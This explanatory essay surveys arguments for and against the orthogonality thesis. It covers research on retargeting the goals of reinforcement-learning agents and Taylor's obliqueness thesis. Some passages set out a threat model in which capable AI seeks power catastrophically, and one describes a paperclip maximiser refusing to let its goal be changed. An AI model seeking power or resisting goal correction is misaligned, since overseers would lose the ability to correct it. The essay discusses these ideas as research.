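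One item on his list does rest on evidence. The denier must also hold that a rich and highly motivated society, counted as the agent, could not achieve *G*. Armstrong says this contradicts everything we know about human nature, and for paperclips it is hard to disagree. The argument does not require finding a separate goal inside the society. However, the members of a paperclip-making society would keep their curiosity and their concern for their families. Someone who thinks, as Heylighen does, that evolved intelligence is full of values could say that much of the society's ability to make paperclips came from those values.

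The second step is about machines as capable as people:

1. If programmers write a utility function into an AI, they can write a different one instead.
2. If any human being has ever had a certain goal and we can build human-level AI, we can build one with a similar goal, if only by copying that person's brain.
3. People will pursue an even wider range of instrumental goals. With a gun to their head, they will do almost anything, and the gun does not make them less intelligent.
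4. An AI could contain both the gunman and the captive, as one component that checks progress towards *G* and another that it threatens.
5. So a human-level AI could have almost any goal that people can understand.

Armstrong says the first argument makes the thesis "trivially true" for agents with an editable utility function, and he then turns to agents without one. The second argument works for those agents too. It covers human motives ranging from those of saints to those of serial killers, but the resulting agents' other motives are also human.

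The gunman example is less convincing. The captive makes paperclips only to stay alive. Armstrong can still say that the whole system has the goal of making paperclips, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But the gunman is a simple component, while the captive is as clever as a person. If the captive disarmed the gunman, it would stop making paperclips. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike captive would soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but other minds may not share this human tendency.

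Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, which concerns superhuman AI. He distinguishes two ways it could fail. *Incompleteness* means that no superintelligence we design could have certain large classes of goals. *Convergence* is the stronger claim that every superintelligence we design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

Armstrong's argument against convergence starts from a designer who has goal *G* and can build a superintelligence. The designer wants the machine to share *G*, and would take precautions if its goals seemed likely to drift. Convergence would require these precautions to fail for almost every *G*, even when the designer knew the drift was coming. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness,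 since it is more plausible that a superintelligence could not have a few kinds of goal. The argument also depends on the two earlier steps, which argue that such a designer could exist and that the machine could be built.

Armstrong's other main argument uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately. Suppose we connect an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips, so the pair behaves like a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. If no such pair could work, either oracles are impossible or their predictions are useful only for some goals. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions.

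The oracle example shows that a mind can be useful to someone with a different goal even if its own goal can't be replaced. It assumes that a system can report its predictions honestly, whatever its own goal is. The human-level AI also still has to think of the questions. With 30 possible moves at each turn, a player can't ask about every line of play and has to decide which ones deserve attention.

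Armstrong says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, though they make it more likely.

### Planning for money and planning for paperclips

Yudkowsky argues more directly for strong orthogonality by imagining an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip. People could plan well how to make paperclips to earn the money, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well, provided that no other part of its thinking had to be harder.

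The first part of this argument is very plausible, because people take on strange instrumental goals every day. It does not assume that human minds have a separate component for a terminal goal. The condition about the rest of the agent's thinking is a problem, because the paid workers still want food, company and interesting problems, and these wants shape what they notice and learn. The alien's offer changes one of their instrumental goals but not their terminal goals, so it is little evidence about an agent whose only terminal goal is to make paperclips.

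Yudkowsky answers that such an agent can do for the sake of paperclips whatever we do for other reasons. It does not need to enjoy science as long as it understands that science leads to better factories. A critic who says that the agent would suffer from a lack of curiosity is describing a better way to make paperclips, which a capable agent could see as well as the critic can. This reply works well for activities an agent can deliberately choose, such as research, but less well for habits of attention that operate before the agent has anything to choose between.

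The Arbital page gives several other arguments, one of which is that the space of possible minds is enormous. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and any of them could be a counterexample to the claim that no mind has a certain property. Yudkowsky concedes that this argument works equally well for any property. It also fails when a mind would need two properties that conflict. For example, there are infinitely many whole numbers above 2, but none of them is both even and prime.

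Another argument, from Yudkowsky, borrows from Hume but assumes less than Hume's theory of motivation. It relies only on the observation that we can answer many factual questions without deciding what anyone ought to do. For example, we can find out whether the sun is shining before asking whether it would be better to go outside. A paperclip maximiser only has to consider factual questions like this. It can take a person apart for raw materials without ever considering the value of human life, so it doesn't disagree with us about that value. The thesis therefore doesn't imply that all moral views are equally good. The argument makes a paperclip maximiser easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that a limited agent could decide which factual questions to ask without some values to guide it.

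Yudkowsky also argues that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he would expect murders to follow. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent, because it would expect fewer paperclips. The argument starts from an agent that already has the goal and understands it well enough to protect it, so it cannot show that such an agent is possible.

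Mathematical specifications do show this for agents with unlimited computing power. Researchers have written formulas for agents that pursue any utility function they are given. By early 2017 they also had versions that could reason about themselves and keep their goals, although the computing time grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential. The goal is a separate part of these designs. Yudkowsky argues that someone who expects every AI to end up valuing all sentient life must believe that these procedures can be made efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips.

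That is a fair demand to make of someone who expects every AI to become kind. Other critics may suspect only that efficient agents rely on shortcuts suited to particular goals, so that some goals require more intelligence than others. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to such a view. Perhaps only some goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited resources, for instance because retraining can properly check only goals that concern the agent's own sense data. Kindness to people might not be one of the stable goals, in which case the failure of the orthogonality thesis would be bad news.

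### From possible to probable

Suppose that a company can build a robot with any of 1,000 goals, and 999 of them are harmful. If it picks a goal at random, the robot has a 99.9 per cent chance of being harmful. If its engineers aim for the harmless goal and succeed 95 per cent of the time, the chance is 5 per cent. Orthogonality is true in both cases, since every goal is available. We therefore can't infer from it how likely a robot is to be harmful, how often people will aim at good goals, or how hard those goals are to instil.

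Armstrong accepts this. A particular team will build the first AIs with particular goals in mind, so he thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that making an AI intelligent will not give it good goals. Bostrom names three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want even though the thesis is true. We may know what its designers intended and how competent they were, or that they copied it from a human brain. We can also work out which instrumental goals would serve almost any terminal goal. He adds that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human values. This is a claim about which goals are likely, and the thesis does not support it.

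*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) argues that people defend the modest claim that an intelligent AI *could* have almost any goal, but then speak as if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, so that a friendly AI would be an extraordinary stroke of luck. The essay attributes this shift partly to the word "orthogonality", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated". It also gives reasons why intelligence and human-friendly goals might go together. For example, almost every developer wants an AI that people can live with, and copying evolved brains might turn out to be the most practical way to build one.

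The evidence that readers make this inference is weak. In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though an early comment may have influenced them.

In the replies, one commenter agreed that "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument, but doubted that many experts make it. The commenter said that the thesis is only a small part of the case and needs other arguments to support the conclusion, and that programmers obviously do not pick algorithms at random. The essay's author replied that the worry was about non-experts, who donate and choose careers based on what they think the thesis says.

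Another commenter used Ben Garfinkel's example of cars, which could in principle have any goals. That possibility tells us next to nothing about the goals cars will have. The commenter accused Yudkowsky of ignoring this in a short argument he made to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky argued there that unfriendly AI is a critical problem because of orthogonality, the harmful side effects of most goals, and the possibility of rapid progress. A third participant pointed out that the critic had not seen Yudkowsky's next sentence, where he promises further reasons to think the problem is difficult.

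Much of the remaining disagreement was about the phrase "by default". One participant considered AI unfriendly by default if an AI picked at random would probably be unfriendly. Another took the default to be whatever happens if developers carry on as usual, without special efforts to prevent catastrophe. AI could be unfriendly by default under one definition and not the other, because developers carrying on as usual still choose what to build.

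The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the thesis a more exact place in the argument for catastrophic risk:

1. Agents with most possible terminal goals tend to seek power, because power is useful for achieving them.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular terminal goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power (the orthogonality thesis).
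3. It is hard to give an AI the goals we want, or at least to be confident before using it that we have succeeded (alignment difficulty).
4. So we should not be extremely confident, before using a capable AI, that we have removed its tendency to seek power.
5. An AI with superhuman abilities that sought power could be catastrophic for humanity.
6. So building such an AI carries a risk of catastrophe.

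The second line rules out the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would turn out well whatever its makers did. Line 4 depends mostly on the third line, which needs evidence of its own. Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will prove to be hard, and cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that agents built from language models are easier to align than agents trained by reward.

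Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say the prediction that AI will far surpass us concerns general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at choosing means. If so, the two premises can't be combined. Bostrom could reply that he means skill at prediction and planning throughout, and that this skill gives a system power over the world. Müller and Cannon think at least one premise would then be false. They still accept that an AI with only this instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

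## Can a working planner be given a new goal without losing its skill?

Armstrong's arguments leave open whether an agent with limited computing power could exchange one terminal goal for another and still plan well. Engineers can test a smaller version of this question when they reuse a trained system for a new task. In their experiments the goal is usually a reward, so they replace it by rewarding the agent for something else in the same environment.

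A typical planner that learns from experience has four parts: a world model, an evaluation function (called a critic), a reward predictor that estimates how much reward the next state will bring, and a *policy*, or rule that gives an action for every situation. Only the world model describes the surroundings without reference to the goal, so the obvious plan is to keep it and replace the other three.

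### Keeping the model and replacing the reward

Suppose the owner of the clip-maximiser decides to collect stamps instead. If the agent's model predicts the market's offers accurately, the owner can replace "one point per clip" with "one point per stamp". The agent can then learn to trade for stamps by practising inside its model, without visiting the market.

This works only if the model kept track of stamps, which an agent trading for clips doesn't need to do. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) describe today's learned models as generally tied to the task they were trained on. Their model predicts reward using only a set of explicit symbols in its description of the state. The agent can then adapt to a new reward defined over the same symbols without further experience. If the symbols were the numbers of clips and stamps,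 a reward for red clips would still require new learning.

### Passing the goal in as an input

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input along with its observations. Zhu writes it as π(*a* | *h*, *g*), the probability of action *a* given the task *g* and the history *h* of what the agent has seen and done. The policy is trained to earn a high average reward across many tasks. Changing *g* after training gives it a new goal, much as a passenger gives a taxi driver a different address.

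A policy trained for many goals may perform worse on each one than a policy trained for that goal alone. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested this on a simulated human body with 50 target poses. Agents trained from scratch for a single pose reached it 98 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a goal-conditioned policy trained with the same basic learning method.

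The input must also be able to express the goal. A policy that accepts only target poses cannot take "walk while keeping one hand raised" as an instruction. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) compares such policies with planning in a learned model. Methods without a model did best when they had plenty of good data, but planning handled unfamiliar layouts better and needed less data.

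### Successor representations

Another design stores predictions about the future in a form that works with any reward. Suppose an agent always follows the same policy. Let *P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, *r* the list of rewards for being in each state, and γ the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The value of a state is its own reward plus the shrunken value of whatever comes next:

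*V* = *r* + γ*PV*

Solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*I* − γ*P*)<sup>−1</sup> *r*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The matrix (*I* − γ*P*)<sup>−1</sup> is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It depends on the surroundings and the policy, but not on the reward. Each entry gives the number of visits the agent can expect to make to one state after starting from another, with later visits counting for less.

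Take a world with two states, where state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 repeats for ever. With γ = 0.5, the matrix is

[[1, 1], [0, 2]]

In the first row, the agent starts in state 1. It visits state 1 once and then stays in state 2, which counts as 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 visit. In the second row, the agent starts in state 2 and never visits state 1. Its time in state 2 counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 visits.

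If only state 1 brings a reward, *r* is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the matrix gives the values (1, 0). If only state 2 brings a reward, *r* is (0, 1) and the values are (1, 2). The agent can compute the values of the states under a new goal with one multiplication and no new experience.

However, these values hold only for a fixed way of acting. Suppose the agent could also choose to stay in state 1. When only state 1 brings a reward, staying there forever is worth 2. The matrix gives state 1 a value of 1 because it describes an agent that always moves on. It correctly predicts how well the old way of acting would serve the new goal, but it doesn't provide a better way of acting.

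Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, relax this restriction by giving the agent a library of policies. They describe what happens at each step by a few *features*, such as clips gained and stamps gained, and describe a goal by a list of weights **w**, one for each feature. For every policy π in the library, the agent stores its *successor features* ψ, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on. The value of that action under a new goal is then

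*Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) = ψ<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) · **w**

The agent calculates this value for every policy and every action, then takes the action with the highest value, which is a form of *generalised policy improvement*. In the two-state world, a second policy that always stays put has the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]]. Suppose the agent is in state 1. If only state 1 brings a reward, staying is worth 2 and moving on is worth 1, so the agent stays. If only state 2 brings a reward, staying is worth 0 and moving on is worth 1, so the agent moves on.

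Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored estimates are exact, the agent does at least as well at the new goal as any policy in its library would. It can do better than all of them by following different policies in different states. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects whose values changed at random 250 times. It collected more than twice as much reward as an agent using an earlier method of reusing old policies.

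A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour. With exact estimates, the loss is at most

2φ<sub>max</sub> ‖**w** − **w**′‖ / (1 − γ)

where **w**′ is the most similar goal that the agent has already learned to pursue and φ<sub>max</sub> is the greatest length of the feature list. The guarantee is therefore strong for goals close to an old one and weak for the rest. If every list of weights has length 1, the bound rules nothing out once the distance between the goals reaches 1. Reversing a goal puts it at a distance of 2.

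Somebody also has to choose the features. *Forward–backward representations* avoid this by learning a family of policies and a compressed successor representation for each. Given samples of a new reward, the agent calculates which policy to follow. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this approach, unlike one based on fixed features, can in theory handle any reward.

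In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that the compressed representation can be exact only if it has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer, the error in the estimated values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. In the two-state world, for example, if one number had to summarise the future, the values for any two rewards would be multiples of each other, but (1, 0) and (1, 2) are not. A simpler version, which learns the representation for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, performed 24 per cent better on average across ten sets of control tasks.

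This theorem limits how many goals an agent can be prepared for at once. It does not rule out any particular goal, since a designer could use the same memory for whichever rewards the agent would need.

### Agents that learn before they have a task

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, measured how useful a world model is when an agent builds it without pursuing the task it will later face. Each agent explored under one of 24 built-in motivations, such as curiosity, which in its simplest form rewards the agent for events it failed to predict. They trained a separate policy for the task only inside the world model, and the task's reward did not influence the model or where the agent explored.

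On 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, many of these agents matched agents rewarded for the task throughout training. In Craftax, a game that resembles a simplified Minecraft, the best reached only 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. The researchers attribute the gap to the need to gather materials and combine them in the right order. An explorer may never see the later stages of the game, and then its model can't predict them well.

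The researchers then kept the world model and the recorded experience but restarted the policy, the critic and the reward predictor. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, the best of these agents scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score. This comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of earlier exploration, so the method saves experience overall only if the same model is reused for several goals.

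Practising longer inside the model sometimes did harm. In Craftax, increasing practice from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the agents' first attempts at the real game but made them worse at learning from it afterwards. With 500,000 updates, their first attempts were no better and their later learning was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy had become committed to the parts of the game that the model already represented. In a simpler walking task, more practice improved both first attempts and later learning.

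Tirinzoni and colleagues used forward–backward representations to control their simulated human body. They gave the finished agent 45 rewards that it had not trained on, for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. It earned 61 per cent as much as agents trained from scratch for each reward, and a larger version reached 72 per cent. Fifty people who watched clips judged that the original version and the separately trained agents completed these tasks about equally often. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to a real humanoid robot, which accepts rewards, target poses or demonstrations without retraining.

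The same experiment included a planner that used the simulator itself as a perfect world model and could accept any reward immediately. It earned about 18 per cent more than the original forward–backward agent, but still much less than the specialists. It also needed at least half an hour to plan ten seconds of movement, while the forward–backward agent needed about twelve seconds in all to process the reward and act. Much of a specialist's advantage is in habits that let it act without searching.

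Training had already shaped each of these agents before it was given a new goal. Curiosity is a goal, and it determines what the agent sees. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained their agent to stay close to about 29 hours of recorded human movement, and it struggled with tasks unlike those recordings, such as moving around on the ground. An agent can be ready for many new goals but much better prepared for some than others.

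### From winning at chess to losing

In losing chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces or having no legal move. Captures are compulsory and the king is an ordinary piece, but otherwise the pieces move as usual. The table shows what would happen to the parts of a chess program if it had to play this game.

| Part of the program | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Rules for how pieces move | Keep, but make captures compulsory |
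| Tree search and alpha–beta pruning | Keep |
| Evaluation function that counts its own pieces as an advantage | Replace |
| Rule that skips moves giving away the queen | Remove, since such a move may now be the best |
| Habit of trying moves that protect its pieces | Relearn |
| Records of past games | Keep for how pieces move, but collect new games for strategy |

Opening habits from ordinary chess are particularly harmful in losing chess. Black can force a win after at least 13 of White's 20 possible first moves, including the two most popular in ordinary chess, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Records of ordinary games also contain few examples of how to play the hardest part of losing chess, endings with only two pieces on the board, because the players were trying to keep their pieces.

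Reversing the sign of the old evaluation function does not solve the problem, because the opponent's goal has changed too. Hex, the connection game from Jones's experiment, has a variant called Misère Hex, in which whoever connects their two sides loses. Suppose two cells are empty, the opponent moves next, and one of the cells will complete a connection for whoever fills it. In ordinary Hex, the opponent takes that cell and wins. In Misère Hex, the opponent takes the other cell, which forces us to complete our own connection and lose. The position is lost for us in both games, so reversing the sign would wrongly score it as a win in Misère Hex.

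Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested a change of goal in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, using programs that combine tree search with a trained network. Misère Hex has the same board and legal moves as ordinary Hex, but a player who connects their two sides loses instead of winning. A program trained at ordinary Hex on an 11×11 board lost all 300 games of Misère Hex against one trained at that game. It could still search and it followed the new rules, but its network's estimates were still based on the goal of ordinary Hex.

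The researchers then trained the Hex network at Misère Hex for 20 hours, the same length of time its opponent had trained. It then won 98.3 per cent of the games, so its training at ordinary Hex had given it a large advantage. Understanding which groups of tokens are about to connect presumably still helps in Misère Hex, even though a player wants to avoid connecting them.

Skill at an old goal can also make a new one harder to learn. A network that had learned Hex on a 19×19 board won only 3.3 per cent of its games after the same 20 hours of training at Misère Hex on the smaller board. With those hours spent on ordinary Hex on the smaller board instead, it won 44.7 per cent against a network trained on that board from the start. The change of board alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. These figures come from single training runs, so chance may account for part of the difference.

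Agents cope better with smaller changes. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that agents trained on standard Atari games often played variants of them surprisingly well without retraining. Some Breakout agents even did better on a variant than agents trained on it. Other variants required further learning.

The learning method carries over to a new game more easily than the skill it produces. Older chess programs relied on handwritten evaluation functions and move-ordering rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero replaced these with networks that learned from its own games, using the same algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But AlphaZero needed a new network for each game. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook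 *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

### The argument from Minecraft

Jessica Taylor uses the difficulty of training agents to argue against the orthogonality thesis, or at least against its usefulness. For example, rewarding an agent only when it beats the video game Minecraft fails in practice, because a beginner never wins and so never learns what was good about its play. Researchers get a much better player through *reward shaping*, which means rewarding intermediate achievements such as exploring or finding new resources.

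Rewarding intermediate steps can make learning much faster. Suppose a game requires ten discoveries in a fixed order, and an agent that has mastered the earlier ones has a one-in-ten chance of making the next on each attempt. Rewarded for each discovery, the agent needs about 100 attempts to learn all ten. If it is rewarded only at the end, it learns nothing until it makes all ten by chance in a single attempt, which happens about once in ten billion attempts.

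The shaped agent is better at winning even though it isn't rewarded for winning. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, is not orthogonal, because some reward functions produce more capable agents than others. She suspects the same is true of almost every way of building agents. Keller and colleagues' results in Craftax fit this suggestion. Curiosity produced the most useful world models, while many other motivations were no better than exploring at random.

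The usual reply is that this argument is about how agents are trained, not which agents can exist. A capable agent that cares only about winning may be possible even if one training method never finds it, and another method may produce it. For example, a designer could train an agent with intermediate rewards, keep its world model, and then train a new policy for victory alone. Once the agent knows enough about the game, it can gather resources as an instrumental goal without being rewarded for it.

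Rewarding only victory can work. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, with no separate reward for capturing pieces or controlling the centre. Because it played against itself, it had an opponent it could beat even as a beginner, and every decisive game gave it an example of a win. A beginner in Minecraft has no such opponent, so the difficulty of learning from victory alone depends on the game and the training method as well as the goal.

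Taylor accepts that some design may be able to combine intelligence with any goal, but objects that we learn little from this about the agents that people or evolution actually produce. This is a good objection to using the thesis to predict what real agents will want. It does not refute weak orthogonality, which requires only that a suitable agent be possible. It also does not refute strong orthogonality unless the difficulty remains after training, for example because the finished agent must keep valuing exploration for its own sake to play well.

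Intermediate goals are easiest to replace when the design keeps them separate. Keller and colleagues could discard the policy and the critic because these were distinct components. If a single network had learned both to predict the game and to favor exploring it, an engineer might not know how to remove the preference for exploring without damaging the ability to predict.

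## Do beliefs and values separate in an agent with limited computing power?

Jessica Taylor thinks most minds resemble that single network. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she argues that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs, which become more accurate as the agent becomes more intelligent, and values, which stay the same.

The name refers to Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph. If strong orthogonality is true, an agent can become more intelligent without changing its goal, and keeping the goal fixed adds no difficulty. Taylor contrasts this with *diagonality*, the claim that all agents' terminal goals converge as intelligence grows. She rejects both, arguing that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals, but that agents that start out different need not end up with the same ones.

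She says little against diagonality. An agent that wants only paperclips seems coherent, and she thinks anyone who claims that all goals converge should have to justify that claim. Most of her arguments are about strong orthogonality.

### Ideal reasoning is out of reach

Ana's calculation about the train kept her probabilities separate from her utilities. Real agents cannot do the same for a complicated world because it has too many possibilities to check, so they rely on shortcuts. Taylor therefore objects to defending the orthogonality thesis with the expected utility formula, since the formula describes an agent that is already impossibly intelligent.

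She adds that intelligence affects the form of an agent's preferences. Suppose a simple agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. A trader can swap the agent's apple for a plum, the plum for a pear, and the pear for the original apple. The agent has lost three pence, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. A more intelligent agent would presumably notice and stop. Taylor concludes that intelligent agents tend towards preferences that fit a utility function and unintelligent agents do not, which contradicts strong orthogonality. She thinks it also casts doubt on the weak version, because keeping circular preferences would limit how intelligent an agent could become.

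This argument rules out some forms of preference but does little to restrict their content. A participant in a discussion on Arbital noted that the usual orthogonality arguments still work for agents without circular preferences, since these should still include both a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser. The step from money pumps to utility functions is also disputed. *There are no coherence theorems* claims that no theorem shows an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility to avoid losing money this way. For example, an agent might have no view on whether a bicycle is better than a holiday, and still avoid these losses by remembering what it has already turned down.

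The axioms don't support orthogonality much either. A commenter on Taylor's essay observed that they are a very weak constraint. A paperclip maximiser can satisfy them, but capable agents may be subject to other constraints that it cannot satisfy.

Another commenter asked why a limited agent's goals should have to be manageable, given that people often want things they cannot achieve. Taylor answered that she was thinking of goals an agent cannot even represent. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and one that cannot do mathematics will not care about elegant proofs. Bostrom already allows for this kind of exception. The exception makes intelligence and values correlate among existing animals, but a very intelligent agent could still have a simple goal.

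### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor next argues that we can redescribe an agent by moving part of its values into its beliefs. Suppose the clip-maximiser thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that today is a festival day and 1/2 that it is an ordinary market day. Stall A would give it 8 clips on a festival day and 2 on an ordinary day. Stall B would give it 4 on either day.

Now imagine an imitator that thinks the probability of a festival is 2/3, but values clips half as much on festival days.

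| | Clip-maximiser | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a festival | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of a clip on a festival day | 1 | 1/2 |
| Value of a clip on an ordinary day | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of stall A | 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 2 = 5 | 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 2 = 3.33 |
| Expected utility of stall B | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 4 = 4 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.67 |

Both agents choose stall A. The same holds whatever the stalls offer. If an action has utility *u*<sub>1</sub> on a festival day and *u*<sub>2</sub> on an ordinary day, the imitator's expected utility is

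2/3 × *u*<sub>1</sub>/2 + 1/3 × *u*<sub>2</sub> = 1/3 × (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>) = 2/3 × (1/2 × *u*<sub>1</sub> + 1/2 × *u*<sub>2</sub>)

which is always two-thirds of the clip-maximiser's. Multiplying every option by the same positive number cannot change which is best. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. Replace the probability P(*w*) of each world *w* with any other positive probability Q(*w*), multiply the utilities in that world by P(*w*)/Q(*w*), and every choice stays the same.

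Taylor infers that an agent's behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and values. Hardly anyone thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, so she thinks that if beliefs and values are interchangeable, values are probably not independent of it either. She notes that Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which an alien pays for paperclips, depends on the same interchange. He asks us to imagine people with ordinary values and a strange belief about payment instead of people who simply want paperclips.

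The clip-maximiser's utility, however, depends only on how many clips it gets, while the imitator's also depends on what day it is. If we require a clip to be worth the same in every world, only the clip-maximiser's probabilities fit its choices, and the imitator looks contrived.

But this requires us to know what counts as the same outcome. Suppose that a clip buys one stamp on a festival day and two on an ordinary day. The imitator could then be an agent that wants stamps, values every stamp equally, and thinks a festival is twice as likely as an ordinary day. If we count in stamps instead of clips, it is the clip-maximiser whose values change with the day. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probabilities we infer from choices depend on which outcomes we treat as constant. Baccelli adds that we cannot tell from the choices alone which outcomes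 to treat that way.

Abram Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* presents a related result, based on ideas from Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant. It represents each event as a point, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its value on the vertical axis. Rotating all the points together by a small enough angle changes the probabilities and values but not the order of preference. In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in. The traveller goes left because the left path is very good in one world and only fairly bad in the other. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the traveller still goes left but has peculiar beliefs. The probability of being in the world that favours the left path is now about 25 per cent if they go left and 69 per cent if they go right, as if their choice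 were evidence about which world they are in. Demski acknowledges that Leonard Savage's axioms for decision theory rule out such rotations, but considers this cheating. One commenter wondered whether the result was more than a neat mathematical trick.

We can sometimes tell the clip-maximiser from its imitator by watching how they learn. Suppose both study a long record in which festivals fall on exactly half of all market days. The clip-maximiser already gives a festival a probability of 1/2, so it changes nothing. The imitator lowers its probability from 2/3 to 1/2. If its values stay the same, both stalls are now worth 3 to it, so it no longer prefers A. To keep matching the clip-maximiser, its values would have to depend on the record as well.

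Taylor assumes that what holds for ideal agents probably holds for limited ones too. Baccelli's results make this less certain. If an agent maximises expected utility and cannot influence which world it is in, its choices are never enough to determine what it believes. They are sometimes enough if the agent uses another decision rule, such as judging each option by the least favourable of several sets of probabilities, provided that utility depends on the world in the same way for every action. The rules Baccelli considers do not model limited computing power, but they show that the ambiguity does not necessarily extend to non-ideal agents.

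An observer may be unable to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values even when the agent stores them separately. If a program keeps its probabilities in one file and its utilities in another, an engineer can edit the utilities, even though many other pairs of files would have produced the same choices. The duality also leaves too many ways to separate beliefs from values, so it doesn't show that they are inseparable. Taylor considers the argument from duality weaker than her argument about ideal reasoning. She also recognises that someone could reply that an agent's values and some of its beliefs are independent of its intelligence, while its other beliefs are not.

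### Opinions that no proof can settle

Taylor answers that reply by drawing on a theory of how limited agents could reason about mathematics. Calculation alone can give us the 87,653rd digit of π, but someone who hasn't done the calculation is uncertain about it. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any other truth, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

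*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proofs. It sets a price for every statement, as if selling shares that pay a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading with it while risking only a limited amount.

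Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price eventually settles. The prices of provable statements go to one dollar, and those of refutable statements go to zero. The prices of *undecidable* statements, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, settle somewhere in between.

Taylor suggests adding an undefined term for value to the language. Suppose an inductor charges 70 cents for "everything made of bent wire is worth having" and 40 cents for "every paperclip is worth having". Given that paperclips are made of bent wire, the second statement is true whenever the first is. A trader can sell a share in the wire statement, buy one in the paperclip statement, and keep the 30-cent difference without risk. To avoid losing money this way forever, the inductor has to price the paperclip statement at least as high as the wire statement. Logic requires nothing more, so the prices might settle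 at 50 cents for wire and 60 for paperclips, or at 20 and 90.

Thinking does not fully determine these prices, which counts against diagonality. The prices also change as the inductor thinks, so they do not behave like a goal that is independent of intelligence. They are hard to separate out as the "value" part of the system, because one often cannot tell in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she used to work, tried and failed to reinterpret logical induction as ordinary updating from fixed initial probabilities. If they had succeeded, a designer might have been able to specify at the start the part of the system that thinking does not determine.

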